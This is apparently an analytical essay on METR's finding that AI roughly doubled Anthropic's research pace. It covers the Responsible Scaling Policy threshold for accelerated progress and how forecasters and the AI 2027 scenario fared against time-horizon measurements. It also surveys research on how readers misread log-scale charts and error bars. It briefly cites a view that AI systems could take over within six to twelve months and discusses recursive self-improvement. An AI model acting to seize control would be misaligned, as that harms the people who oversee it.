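Anthropic's redactions did not change what METR's staff saw, so they do not make METR's judgment worse, but they prevent anyone else from finding a mistake in it. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Outsiders can examine the curve, and Ord's 1.4 is a reasonable reading of it. They can also give METR's higher figure some extra weight, because METR has no stake in a high number and had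 expected a lower one.

### Two years of progress in one

The difference between 1.9 and 2 has practical consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely by the time it crosses that threshold.

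Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate that it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main study, was more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also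 found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The curve is too uncertain to show whether the ratio has reached 2. If the uncertainty in the ratio is roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is about 37% if the bell is centred on 1.9, and about 56% if it is centred on the middle of METR's interval. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace over the earlier period, while the policy refers to the fastest pace the company had sustained. If the fastest pace was 20% above the average, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But the policy also counts what Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before its measured progress had doubled.

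Anthropic's public position changed within weeks. In the week of METR's report, the company said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish then promised a report on where the company stood. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic declared in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications. Such an admission is more believable because it brings demands for stronger safeguards, though signs of acceleration may also appeal to investors.

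### Why the public frontier did not double

The best public models show much less acceleration. The highest score on Epoch's index has risen at a roughly steady pace since 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI reports 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times that rate. Over a little more than a year, the difference is about three points, not much more than the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so one unusually good score could produce most of it.

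If the pace of the public frontier had doubled in October 2025, the best score a year later would have been about 14 points above the old trend. The actual best score was not close to that, so METR's finding cannot mean that AI was advancing twice as fast by every measure.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration is visible only when the chart includes them. But a growing internal lead has a limited effect. Suppose a company's public models improve at the old pace while the lead of its internal models grows from one month to three over a year. The internal models have then made 14 months of progress in 12, which is less than 1.2 times the old pace. To reach 1.9 times, the lead would have to grow by almost 11 months in a year.

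The choice of comparison probably matters more. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Epoch's trend follows whichever company is ahead. A company that starts behind and catches up has a steeper line than the frontier, even if the frontier isn't speeding up. Zvi's rule of thumb, 1.5 AECI points to a month, implies a current pace of 18 points a year, and dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 9.5. Anthropic would then have gone from well below Epoch's 14 points a year to somewhat above it. This is only an illustration, because a point on the AECI may not equal a point on Epoch's index, but it is consistent with METR's ratio falling to 1.4 once other companies' models are included.

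Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same problem with revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. As the company became a larger share of the industry, its growth pulled up the total. But some of that growth came at the expense of competitors, which can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market. Todd thought the test would be whether Anthropic could keep up its usual tenfold annual growth after that.

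The two indexes may also differ because of how Anthropic trains its models. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may train more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would give its models higher scores than Epoch's independent tests do. METR's restriction to well-specified tasks doesn't explain the gap between the two lines, because Epoch's index also consists mostly of such tasks. The restriction does matter when asking whether work that is hard to grade has sped up as much.

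The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's conclusion using public data. Rodriguez says he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. The public record is therefore compatible with a real acceleration at Anthropic, but it provides little evidence that METR's factor of two applies to the whole industry.

### Does twice the progress require ten times the labour?

Cotra argues that a doubling in progress would be a much bigger change inside Anthropic than it sounds, because researchers' work is only one of the things that improve a model.

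Cotra begins with the two sources of progress, which are more computing power for training and better algorithms. Computing power did not grow any faster, so better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to supply a share *f* of progress, they have to improve 1 + 1/*f* times as fast as before to double the overall rate. That is 3 times as fast if the share was a half and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and about how much of it comes from AI.

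The next step is that finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computing power of their own. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the rate of discovery depends equally on the two:

discovery rate = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

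Lastly, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, as if every researcher lived ten days for each calendar day. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

The result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7, the second step would give a factor of about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. An exponent of 0.3 would give 10 to 39. The agreement with the staff's own estimate adds little support because that estimate is weak evidence.

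Conversely, anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up in labour unbelievable has a reason to doubt that AI doubled Anthropic's progress. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, if it meant every employee doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the article's full title, believing the claim would mean radically shortening one's timelines.

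### Who changed their forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that after METR's study, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong, and that the study greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Cotra called the study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

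These large changes are partly due to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three. The subtitle of Cotra's essay gives the result of this "naive extrapolation" as superintelligence within a year. But the slope ratio shows only that the pace changed once. As for whether it will keep changing, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, whether in computing power, data or ideas. METR is not confident even of this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more information.

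Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude does, not from the AECI. Anthropic estimates that the share Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. Assuming that growth continues, Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The work Claude took on first may have been the easiest to hand over, in which case progress would be slower than Todd projects.

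In the scenario *AI 2027*, a speed-up like the one METR found happens in early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of the scenario. This is a comparison of a measurement with an old scenario, not a new forecast by the AI Futures Project. Cotra argues in her essay that, on a naive reading, the finding points to shorter timelines than the group has projected. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had already shortened their timelines in April, commented on a draft of the essay.

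Zvi said he had changed his expectations only slightly, because he had already moved them a long way. He thought people making major revisions were probably right to, but that their earlier estimates must have been wrong. Greenblatt's case supports this, because the top of his expected range, 1.3, is the bottom of the range METR considers plausible.

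## Have people who trusted the trend forecast better than people who doubted it?

Like Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, the best-documented forecasts of that year's test scores have turned out too low, including the one implied by METR's own trend line. Forecasts for 2025 more often turned out too high.

### METR's line against METR's measurements

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the newest leading model on the chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 207 days from that model's release, it would reach 8.2 hours by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest measurements. METR's interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a range of about 6 to 14 hours.

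The table makes the same calculation for four later models. For Mythos it uses the date on which METR reported the result.

| Model | Seven-month trend | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.8 hours (interval 1.8 to 20.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 4.3 hours | at least 16 hours |
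| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.3 hours | about 40 hours (no interval) |

The last value is the weakest in the table because it is a rounded figure, one work week, that Faisal takes from The Information.

The trend's value for Opus 4.5 is inside METR's interval. Its value for Opus 4.6 is below the interval, but a modest error in the starting point could explain that. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was two hours, the trend gives 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6, which is compatible with the measurement. The gap for Astra is too large for this explanation, since even a two-hour start combined with the fastest doubling time in METR's range gives 20 hours, half the reported figure.

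Going from 59 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, or one every 104 days. In the January note for METR, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is almost the same pace. He thought the paper had done well on the two numbers he considered most important, the long-run slope and the date for a one-month horizon. That is generous if we treat them as forecasts. Even if growth returned to the seven-month pace after Astra, models would reach a one-month horizon of 167 working hours in late 2027, at least two years before the 2030 date Kwa gives in the note. The paper's alternative estimate, based only on models from 2024 and 2025, looks better so far, though Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it.

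In March 2025, a forecast based on the seven-month line would therefore have been about six times too low for Astra, while a forecast that models would stay at one hour would have been forty times too low.

### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has a more systematic record from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, people from the industry, economists and policy researchers. Panelists get new questions every month, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

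The panel was sceptical from the start, at least compared with the companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning about. But the experts also differed a great deal, and a median hides most of the variation in their forecasts. About half of that variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

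In the eighth wave of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. Most of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

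The experts' median forecast was for horizons to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December, which means doubling every 216 days. The superforecasters' median implies 209 days, almost exactly METR's original 207. Both groups in effect forecast that the old trend would continue, although METR had already reported in January that horizons since 2024 were doubling in less than half that time.

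Over the longer range, they expected slower progress than the old trend implied. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the best 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. It may already have reached eight hours. Mythos's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If the ratio for Astra is also about five, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The 40-hour figure is second-hand and the ratio comes from another model, so this estimate is only a reason to expect a model to pass eight hours well before 2030.

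The panel also underestimated progress in competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier wave, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33%. The two figures may not refer to the same problems, because the organisers keep adding new ones and one set can be easier than another. The institute still concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

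### Too high for 2025, too low for 2026

A year earlier, forecasters typically erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had expected more progress on benchmarks during 2025 than happened. People who thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive before 2030 tended to give more aggressive forecasts, for example on FrontierMath, so they probably missed by more where the group as a whole was too high. Epoch's writer did not think forecasters in general needed to change their views much because of this.

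Ryan Greenblatt overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it within a few months. In August 2025 he gave up on the eight-hour horizon he had thought plausible by then. He later reported, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been significantly above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 was above them again. He says one such surprise is easy to attribute to chance, and he changed his view after the second.

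Part of his difficulty was that estimates of the outcome kept changing too. In his August post for Redwood Research, he put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. In 2026, he revised the 2025 figure to roughly three and a half months, or a little over 100 days. A forecast of 135 days would have looked right in August but too slow by the following spring.

### *AI 2027*, graded by the people who wrote it

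The scenario *AI 2027* assumed much faster growth than METR's trend line. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, calculated that progress on the quantities the group had predicted was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months of real time, so events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen at the end of 2028.

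Two of the scenario's misses were visible within months. A commenter in the thread by tdo pointed out that the scenario predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 64% in April 2025 to 85% by the end of August. It rose to 75%, roughly half of the predicted gain. Faulty problems that OpenAI later found in the test may explain some of the shortfall. The larger miss was on time horizons. The simplified curve published with the scenario predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes.

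Horizons have since caught up with some of that curve. Naam compares the scenario with the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the scenario's 80% horizon 111 and 114 times too long. His estimates from benchmarks for the same models are 33 and 41 times too long. Dividing the first pair by the second puts the scenario about three times above the benchmarks. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the benchmarks are five or six months behind the scenario, which is not much for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. This doesn't affect Naam's larger complaint that both curves are far above what agents manage in practice.

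The overall grade also depends on how the group treats predictions that are hard to measure. One of these, "uplift", the amount by which AI tools speed up AI development, got only 17%. In a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers says the low grade came mostly from the group revising its estimate of the level of uplift, not of how fast it was rising. The group had written the scenario before METR published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about where it had believed it to be in early 2025. Any grade for uplift is close to a guess because the data vary so widely. The same reader noted that Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups of 30% to 700% with Opus 4.6.

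The scenario predicted faster capability progress than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. The leading AI company was ahead of the scenario's revenue prediction when the group graded the forecast, and further ahead when the writer replied to Second Thoughts. An investor and a safety researcher could therefore fairly grade the forecast quite differently.

METR's November study puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario on the pace of AI research. The AI Futures Project had already brought its own dates forward in April, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly closer again. The group published another update after METR's study. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with that update and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat under 50%, which implies that the AI Futures Project puts it higher.

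*2025 in AI predictions* collects several predictions that were bolder than those in *AI 2027* and failed. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post judges mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, meaning an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does, but it did not. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

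### The plateaus that did not come

People who predicted that progress would level off have done no better. In October 2025, Cole Wyeth predicted a plateau, which METR's figure for Opus 4.5 contradicted two months later. *METR Time Horizons* made a milder prediction, of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which has not come true so far. It may still do so in 2027, since companies cannot keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of their computing power forever.

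The most famous prediction of this kind is the title of a 2022 essay by Gary Marcus, "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, which means improving models only by making them bigger, and that much of the recent progress comes from adding tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work. He may well be right about the cause, but anyone who read the title as a forecast of what AI products would be able to do was badly wrong. The time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to at least 16 hours for Mythos. The chart measures the whole system, including its tools, so an argument about which part caused the progress gives no reason to expect the line to flatten.

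Marcus did better when he attacked a specific claim. In May 2025 he and Ernest Davis ridiculed a Twitter prediction, quoted in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks lasting over an hour. In March 2026, near the deadline, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and there is no reason to think those were the messiest tasks.

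### Scores and effects

The tweet's prediction failed even though the trend behind it held, and something similar has happened so far with Sequoia Capital's forecast from January 2026. If agents started at half an hour of reliable work and doubled that every seven months, they would reach three hours in mid-2027. Mythos reached three hours on METR's 80% measure more than a year before that. But Sequoia was predicting agents that could be relied on at work, and when Hong gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI in November, none met the standard for an employee.

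Extrapolation has predicted test scores well, and the errors in recent forecasts have mostly been underestimates. For effects on the world, hardly anyone made a forecast precise enough to grade, and the available outcomes don't consistently favor either side. Demand has been very strong where people have the newest agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, but that figure doesn't measure how much of a researcher's work the agents have replaced. The cautious forecasts did worse on research speed, where METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is much higher than Greenblatt and METR's own staff had expected.

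Good forecasts of scores also can't settle the disagreement about effects. The same article by Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. The founders expect very capable AI much later than Lifland does, but they don't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. They may think that benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close such AI is. If both sides correctly predict the same score for next year, neither has a reason to change its mind.

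Researchers have begun to collect forecasts of AI's effects, but most will take years to check. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what faster AI research would lead to. Experts on the institute's large panel forecast when AGI will arrive, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives this century, and how AI will rank among historic technologies by 2040. Between the first and eighth waves, nine months of very fast progress on benchmarks, their average ranking moved only slightly towards the optimists, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity.

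Such questions are also hard to word. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after criticism from a blogger called titotal, because one question had asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later answer rather than how likely they thought an outcome was. The AGI question still depends on a future vote of the panel.

### A short record with few independent tests

All these comparisons cover about twenty months and a few dozen models. They are also far from independent, because METR's line, the panel's forecast for the end of 2026, the curve in *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's expectations all concern the same measure, and the run of strong models from Opus 4.5 to Mythos explains most of the errors in 2026. In October 2025, METR's original line would have looked the most accurate. It predicted 1.7 hours for GPT-5, and METR had measured 2.3, while *AI 2027* and Greenblatt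 had both been too high. A year later the same line was far too low, and one slow year could change the ranking again.

Several of the graders were judging their own work. Kwa judged METR's paper, and the AI Futures Project judged its own scenario. The project's grade of 65% was not flattering, and it published its predictions in enough detail for others to check. But it had to choose how to average a test score, a revenue figure and an estimate of uplift, and that choice can change the grade considerably. The institute's panel is better in this respect, because the people who score the forecasts didn't make them.

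Some of the most useful tests will come in the next fourteen months or so. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written to put its author's doubts about *AI 2027* on record, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's finding already makes that doubtful, depending on what counts as meaningful. At the other extreme, Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In an August 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt called it unlikely that models would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes, it would reach one month in late January 2028.

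## Which ways of publishing a chart limit over-reading?

People can over-read even a correctly drawn chart, so better drawing solves only part of the problem. The most useful changes to METR's chart would probably be to put a few essential words and numbers inside the image, so that screenshots include them. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from studies of health news and of charts that don't show AI progress.

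### Steps on a log scale

In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). About half, chosen at random, saw the deaths on a log scale, and the rest saw the same figures on a linear one. The researchers asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. According to their summary for the London School of Economics, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group.

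If those were the only two answers, people could have scored 50% by guessing. The log group did even worse on a similar question about an invented infection, where the paper's regression results imply that about 10% of them answered correctly, compared with 92% of the linear group. They seem to have been making the same mistake rather than guessing. On a log axis, the line flattens when the growth rate falls, even if each week still adds more deaths than the last, and a reader can easily mistake the flatter line for a smaller increase.

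Readers can make the same mistake with METR's chart. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, o1 had 40 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. The step from GPT-4 to o1 is about 1.5 times as tall as the step from o1 to GPT-5, but the first added 36 minutes and the second 140. Someone who judges by height would think the first step added more time.

METR still has a reason to keep the log scale, because it makes a change of pace easier to see. A commenter on the London School of Economics article objected that the researchers had asked only the kind of question that suits a linear graph. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule out that the log scale would do better with other questions.

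The researchers recommend using a linear scale for the general public, or at least showing both scales. METR could add a linear chart beside its current one, but we don't know whether seeing both would help. The researchers considered adding a group that saw both graphs but chose to put more people in the other two groups instead.

The paper's evidence that the scale changes people's attitudes is much weaker. Without statistical adjustments, the two groups did not differ significantly in how worried they were about the health crisis or in any policy preference. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people had answered the questions about the graph. The scale had affected those answers, so adjusting for them can create a difference that the random assignment did not produce. The paper also cites a Canadian study in which the scale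 had no effect on respondents. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect people to misread a log axis, but little reason to expect that changing the axis would change how alarmed they are about AI.

### What readers take from error bars

An error bar can show either a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval shows how precisely a researcher has estimated an average, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A prediction interval shows how much individual results vary, and more data can't reduce that variation.

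In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested how people interpret results shown with confidence intervals or with prediction intervals. They asked participants to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one, but individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Some participants saw confidence intervals and others saw prediction intervals. The researchers analysed 1,743 responses.

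People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals said 67%, which was still too high but much closer. The first group would also pay an average of 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder, compared with 50 for the second group. The expected gain was 17.5.

METR's error bars are confidence intervals. If METR added enough tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 could shrink to a few minutes on either side of 4 hours 49 minutes. The chart would look far more authoritative, but the model would still fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks. If METR's readers behave like Hofman's participants, the narrower interval alone could make them more confident that the model will succeed at any particular task.

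METR could add a second bar that shows how the model's success rate varies with task length. For Opus 4.5, the bar might run from 27 minutes, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, to the length at which it succeeds 20% of the time. METR's curve is symmetrical on a log scale, so the upper end would be at about 52 hours. That figure is an extrapolation, since METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, but the bar would make it hard for readers to believe that the model always succeeds on tasks shorter than five hours and always fails on longer ones.

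Hofman and colleagues also tested two easier remedies. When the caption described both kinds of uncertainty, the difference in what people would pay fell from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. In a second experiment with 1,830 participants, they kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual results, which closed about half of the gap. An explanation under METR's chart would therefore probably help, but less than showing the right quantity.

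Expertise doesn't reliably protect readers from misreading charts. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three experiments on the same confusion and found it even among experts. An older study, *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure until two averages were just significantly different. Judging by the 473 responses, many had severe misconceptions, including about whether it matters that the two averages are independent.

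Every model on METR's chart attempts largely the same tasks. In his January note for METR, Kwa says that models' results are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest. Readers can't conclude from the overlapping intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 that the models are equally good. METR could publish an interval for the ratio of two models' time horizons by drawing the same random sample of tasks for both. Its current bootstrap, as Barry describes it in his March post for METR, treats each model separately.

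METR would probably gain little by removing the dots that mark the central estimates on its error bars and changing nothing else. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. The mark biased people's estimates and decisions, but the effects were small.

### Accurate charts in misleading posts

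Experiments test people who have been told to study a chart, but on social media the larger problem may be the argument that someone attaches to it. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) examined 9,958 Twitter posts from May 2020 to September 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19. Most only reported figures, but 1,539 used a chart to argue for or against something, such as lockdowns or vaccination. The researchers judged that 1,291 of these (84%) contained a serious error of reasoning.

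The usual errors in the posts were claiming that one thing had caused another, picking convenient data, and judging the pandemic against an arbitrary threshold. Design faults such as truncated axes appeared in 11% of the posts with reasoning errors and 13% of those without, so bad design was not the main cause. The research group's website (Visualization Design Lab, 2023) adds that visual tricks fooled almost none of the posters themselves. Only ten posts misread the chart.

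The same errors are easy to make with an accurate chart of AI progress. Someone writing a post can compare two neighbouring models and ignore the rest of the trend, or treat a one-month horizon as the point at which AI replaces employees. A better axis would not prevent either error. The researchers call such charts "vulnerable" because their data are accurate but they lack context that would make a misleading argument harder.

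The two studies measured different things, so the finding of ten misread charts need not contradict the poor results on log scales. Romano's team asked everyone a question with a correct answer, while Lisnic's could find a misreading only if someone posted it, which left out the majority of readers, who posted nothing. Deciding which posts were misleading also took some judgment. Four people rated 400 posts for how deceptive they were, but they disagreed so much that the researchers switched to looking for specific errors in the text. One person then coded the whole collection.

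Screenshots of charts from news outlets, governments or data websites appeared in 55% of the posts, which is the result that matters most for METR. Lee found the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 by hovering over its dot on METR's website. Someone looking at a screenshot can't do that or click through to a list of limitations.

### What METR already does

METR has been more open about its uncertainty than most publishers of AI benchmarks. It gives an interval with each estimate, and its staff publicly warned that the Opus 4.6 result was noisy. When it corrected its curve-fitting mistake, it said how much the mistake had changed the results. Barry's post goes further and lists the main sources of uncertainty in a table, with a rough size for each. This is more useful than a general warning because readers can see which problems are large enough to affect a conclusion.

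For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", instead of a single figure. This was honest, since few of its tasks could have shown where the model's limit was. But people who quote the bound are more likely to drop the words "at least" than the number 16, and without an upper bound, readers can imagine any higher figure. METR could shade the chart above 16 hours to show that its tasks can't measure models there, and any screenshot would then include the warning.

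Charts of ordinary test scores need the same treatment. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once the most widely cited test of language models, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A horizontal line at 93% would have shown readers why scores stopped rising.

The other solution is to keep adding longer tasks, which METR has since done, but timing people on them costs far more than shading part of a chart. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on METR's original longer tasks, three successful timings would take about six attempts and cost up to $48,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take several weeks away from their jobs.

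Kwa's note is the clearest account of what the time horizon doesn't mean, but few people who see the chart will find it. He published it in January 2026, and Matt Shumer's essay still brought METR's doubling time to millions of people in February. Kwa would also like the chart's axis label to include the word "human", which people would still see in a screenshot. "Human working time" would make it much harder to think that the chart shows how long a model can run by itself.

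METR could use the same space to state the success rate and the type of work. A label such as "human time for software tasks that the model completes half the time" is long, but it guards against three of the most common misreadings.

### Did METR drop its own caveats?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis complain that METR's blog and tweets left out the qualifications in METR's paper and extended its claims from software tasks to tasks in general. They wonder whether publicists or an AI wrote the posts.

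The announcement's text included warnings, so the charge is stronger against its title, "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks". People who read only that title would not have learned that the finding was about software, and headlines reach more people than warnings in the body of a post. The paper's title now includes the words "Long Software Tasks".

They also criticise the example tasks printed beside the vertical axis, such as "count words in passage" at two minutes and "find fact on web" at eleven. The times presumably refer to particular passages and facts, but the labels make them seem to apply to every such task. The time given for a kind of task can easily shift. To explain GPT-4's four-minute horizon, Nguyen and Fithian suggest a task like "Google this fact", which METR's chart had placed at eleven minutes.

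Concrete examples make the axis easier to understand, so making them more specific would be better than removing them. METR has published a task in which a programmer must match payments made in different currencies and time zones, and the most difficult version took people 23 hours 37 minutes on average. Readers would be unlikely to mistake this example for a claim about all programming or all work.

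### Do caveats reach the news?

Kwa expects the "hype machine" to strip out METR's caveats. Research on health news suggests that he is right about separate warnings, but that journalists report the main claim more faithfully than he expects.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original research papers and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't exaggerate. Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press releases. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. It was observational, so other differences between the releases could explain part of the pattern.

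Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They changed some releases so that the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence, and added a caveat about cause and effect to others. The press offices didn't always keep the changes, which weakened the comparison. Caveats appeared in 15% of news stories when the researchers had assigned one to the release and in 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

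The differences were larger when the researchers compared the releases as press offices actually sent them out. About 20% of news stories included a caveat when the release had one, and none did when it didn't. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline and claim did, and 32% of the time when they did not. These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause because the groups were no longer random. Neither caveats nor more careful claims appeared to reduce coverage.

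Four out of five stories therefore dropped the caveat even when the journalist's source included it. But a story was much more likely to have a careful headline if its source had one. This suggests that METR should put the limits in the claim itself. They are harder to drop from "Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours" than from "Claude Opus 4.5 has a five-hour time horizon" followed by an explanation.

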